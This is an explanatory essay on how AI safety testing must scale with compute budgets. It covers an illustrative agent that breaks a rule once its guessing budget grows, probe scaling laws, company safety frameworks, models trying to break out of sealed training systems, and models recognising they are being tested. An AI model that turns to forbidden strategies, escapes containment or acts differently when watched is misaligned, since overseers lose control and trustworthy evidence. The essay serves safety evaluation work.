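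Testers can also use a larger budget than the agent will have in use. An owner who plans to allow 500,000 guesses can choose the best program for 1,000,000 and will see it break the rule in every episode. This is easy with inference compute, since a developer can let a model make more attempts, or reason for longer, than any customer is likely to pay for. It is harder with training compute, because the model under test may already be the most expensive one the developer can train.

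Testing at several inference budgets can also distinguish models that score the same at a single budget. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of 100 dangerous tasks and completes one. It might have a 1% chance of success on each attempt at any task, or it might always complete one particular task and never the others. With 100 attempts at each task, it would complete about 63 tasks in the first case and still only one in the second.

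Long runs can produce failures that shorter tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access. It then built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. According to OpenAI, persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. However, the model's training was also new, so this case does not isolate the effect of a larger budget.

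The faster the forbidden strategy can improve, the closer together the tests must be. If its value grows no faster than the budget, a result below 0.1 is enough to clear the agent for a budget six times as large, because the value there will still be below 0.6. The test at 100,000 guesses gives 0.095, and honest work is still best at 600,000 guesses. If the tester checks again at every doubling, a result below 0.3 is enough. Fewer tests therefore require a larger margin. After the first test, covering a thousandfold increase in budget takes four more tests at sixfold steps, ten at doublings and 73 at steps of 10%.

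A tester who sees honest behaviour at one budget and violations at another can find where the behaviour changes with few tests, by repeatedly halving the gap between the budgets on a logarithmic scale. If the budgets are a factor of ten apart, five more tests locate the change to within 10%. This assumes the behaviour changes only once in that interval, which is not guaranteed, as the earlier example with a 2-second deadline showed.

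The warning disappears if the forbidden strategy works only above some threshold. Suppose the agent could infer the code from how long the lock takes to reject each guess, but needed 300,000 timings to do so. The value of this method would be 0 at 100,000 and 200,000 guesses and 1 at 400,000. Extrapolating from ordinary guessing would put the switch point at more than double its true value. A tester who had thought of the timing method could measure progress towards it, such as how much the timings already reveal about the code, but one who had not would get no warning at 100,000 or 200,000 guesses.

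### Extrapolating to the next model

A developer who cannot test at the larger budget has to extrapolate from a trend at smaller ones. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested how well this works for safety probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect, for example, harmful requests. Each new model needs its own probe, and developers normally have to train the probe to find out how good it is.

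Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks included recognising false statements, harmful requests and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A probe's error was the chance that it ranked a random positive example, such as a harmful request, below a random negative one, so guessing would give an error of 0.5.

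With a million labels, the error fell steadily as models grew. For judging whether statements were true, in the Qwen2.5 family of models, the fitted curve was

error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model's size therefore cut the error by about 14%. Over the whole range it fell from 0.18 to 0.056.

To test the trend, Wu and Wei fitted curves to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the probe error on the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit came within 0.02 in only 54% of cases. Predictions improved when the curves were fitted to more model sizes. In the Qwen2.5 family, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 with three model sizes, and 10 of 12 with six.

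A prediction error of 0.02 matters more for large models, whose probes are more accurate. For a model with 32 billion parameters, Wu and Wei predicted that the better of two probe designs would have an error of 0.065 on the truth task. If that prediction is off by up to 0.02 either way, the actual error could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.085, nearly a twofold range. In the Qwen2.5 family, each predicted model was also only about twice the size of the largest one in the fit, so the results give little support for predictions about models ten or a hundred times larger.

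Wu and Wei did successfully forecast a switch point, although the budget was labelled data rather than hardware. A probe that reads a single layer of the network at the last token does better with few labels, while one that reads every layer at every token does better with many. Using models of up to 14 billion parameters, they predicted that the two probes would do equally well on the 32-billion-parameter model at 9,300 labels. The measured figure was 9,100.

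They succeeded because they fitted a separate curve to each design and calculated where the curves crossed. A single smooth curve through the best results can miss a switch from one design to another. In the code-guessing example, the best program earns 0.60 at 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 guesses, so a smooth fit predicts 0.60 at 800,000, but the actual value is 0.76. The violation rate is zero in all three tests, so a fit also predicts zero at 800,000, but the actual rate is 100%. To predict the switch, the tester needs a separate curve for guessing, even though the best program doesn't guess at any of the three tested budgets.

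The probe curves are similarly limited because they predict how accurately a probe can recognise harmful text, not how the model will behave. A larger model could adopt a forbidden strategy even if a probe recognised harmful text more accurately in it. If the larger model also represented harm differently, the old error curve might no longer apply.

### From compute thresholds to safety reviews

Early company policies tied retesting to training compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. An early version of Anthropic's policy included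 a sixfold buffer, intended to make tests give warning well before a model became dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared three companies' policies and found that they typically called for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because it could not confidently predict what a larger model would do. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said numerical predictions might become necessary later. It noted the problem in the new version of its policy and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed tests.

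A fixed period of time covers a wider range of budgets when progress is faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, but would grow 81-fold if the pace doubled. Compute would then grow ninefold in six months instead of threefold, which is more than the old buffer allowed for.

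Anthropic has also dropped a stronger commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite removed the commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic argued that a company that stopped alone could fall behind less careful competitors. A later revision clarified that Anthropic may still pause if it chooses.

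The rewritten policy introduced Risk Reports, which assess the combined risk from Anthropic's models. AI for Less Suffering quotes the company's announcement as promising one every three to six months. The July version defines its thresholds by what models can do, such as replacing Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. It calls on developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one.

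OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires for these documents to be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

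卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the reviews would work. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further training. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later deployment.

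For a safety case to be useful, developers would need to state which budgets its evidence covers. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Smaller runs can reveal faults in the safeguards before developers use them on a more capable model. To justify the large run, developers also have to explain why good behaviour in the small runs should continue. A designer could explain this for a lock that allows only three attempts, but not for a 20-bit code that the agent has been too slow to guess.

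The same problem affects tests of containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of its sealed training systems. The attackers are therefore about as capable as the models the barriers have to hold today. A model late in its training may be stronger than any of those attackers, so passing one test does not show that the barriers will hold for the whole run. OpenAI requires a further safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

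Later that month, OpenAI returned to capability thresholds in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared limits based mainly on perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the criteria at the first would focus on how easily people can monitor the model.

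OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, whereas Wu and Wei's probes became more accurate on larger models. Both can be true because the probes classified short texts with known labels, while OpenAI is concerned with detecting mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's own reasoning and actions. A developer who extrapolated only from the probe results could conclude that oversight was getting easier, even though the more difficult task of monitoring reasoning and actions was getting harder.

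Perplexity is also a poor guide to inference compute, because a trained model has the same perplexity whether its owner lets it reason for a second or a day. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories.

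The European Union's main compute threshold has the same gap. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it does not count computation in use. Other duties may still prompt a review after the model changes. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under the EU rules to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk. Giving an unchanged model a hundred times more time to reason would change neither its perplexity nor its training compute, so only a test at the larger inference budget could show whether its behaviour had changed.
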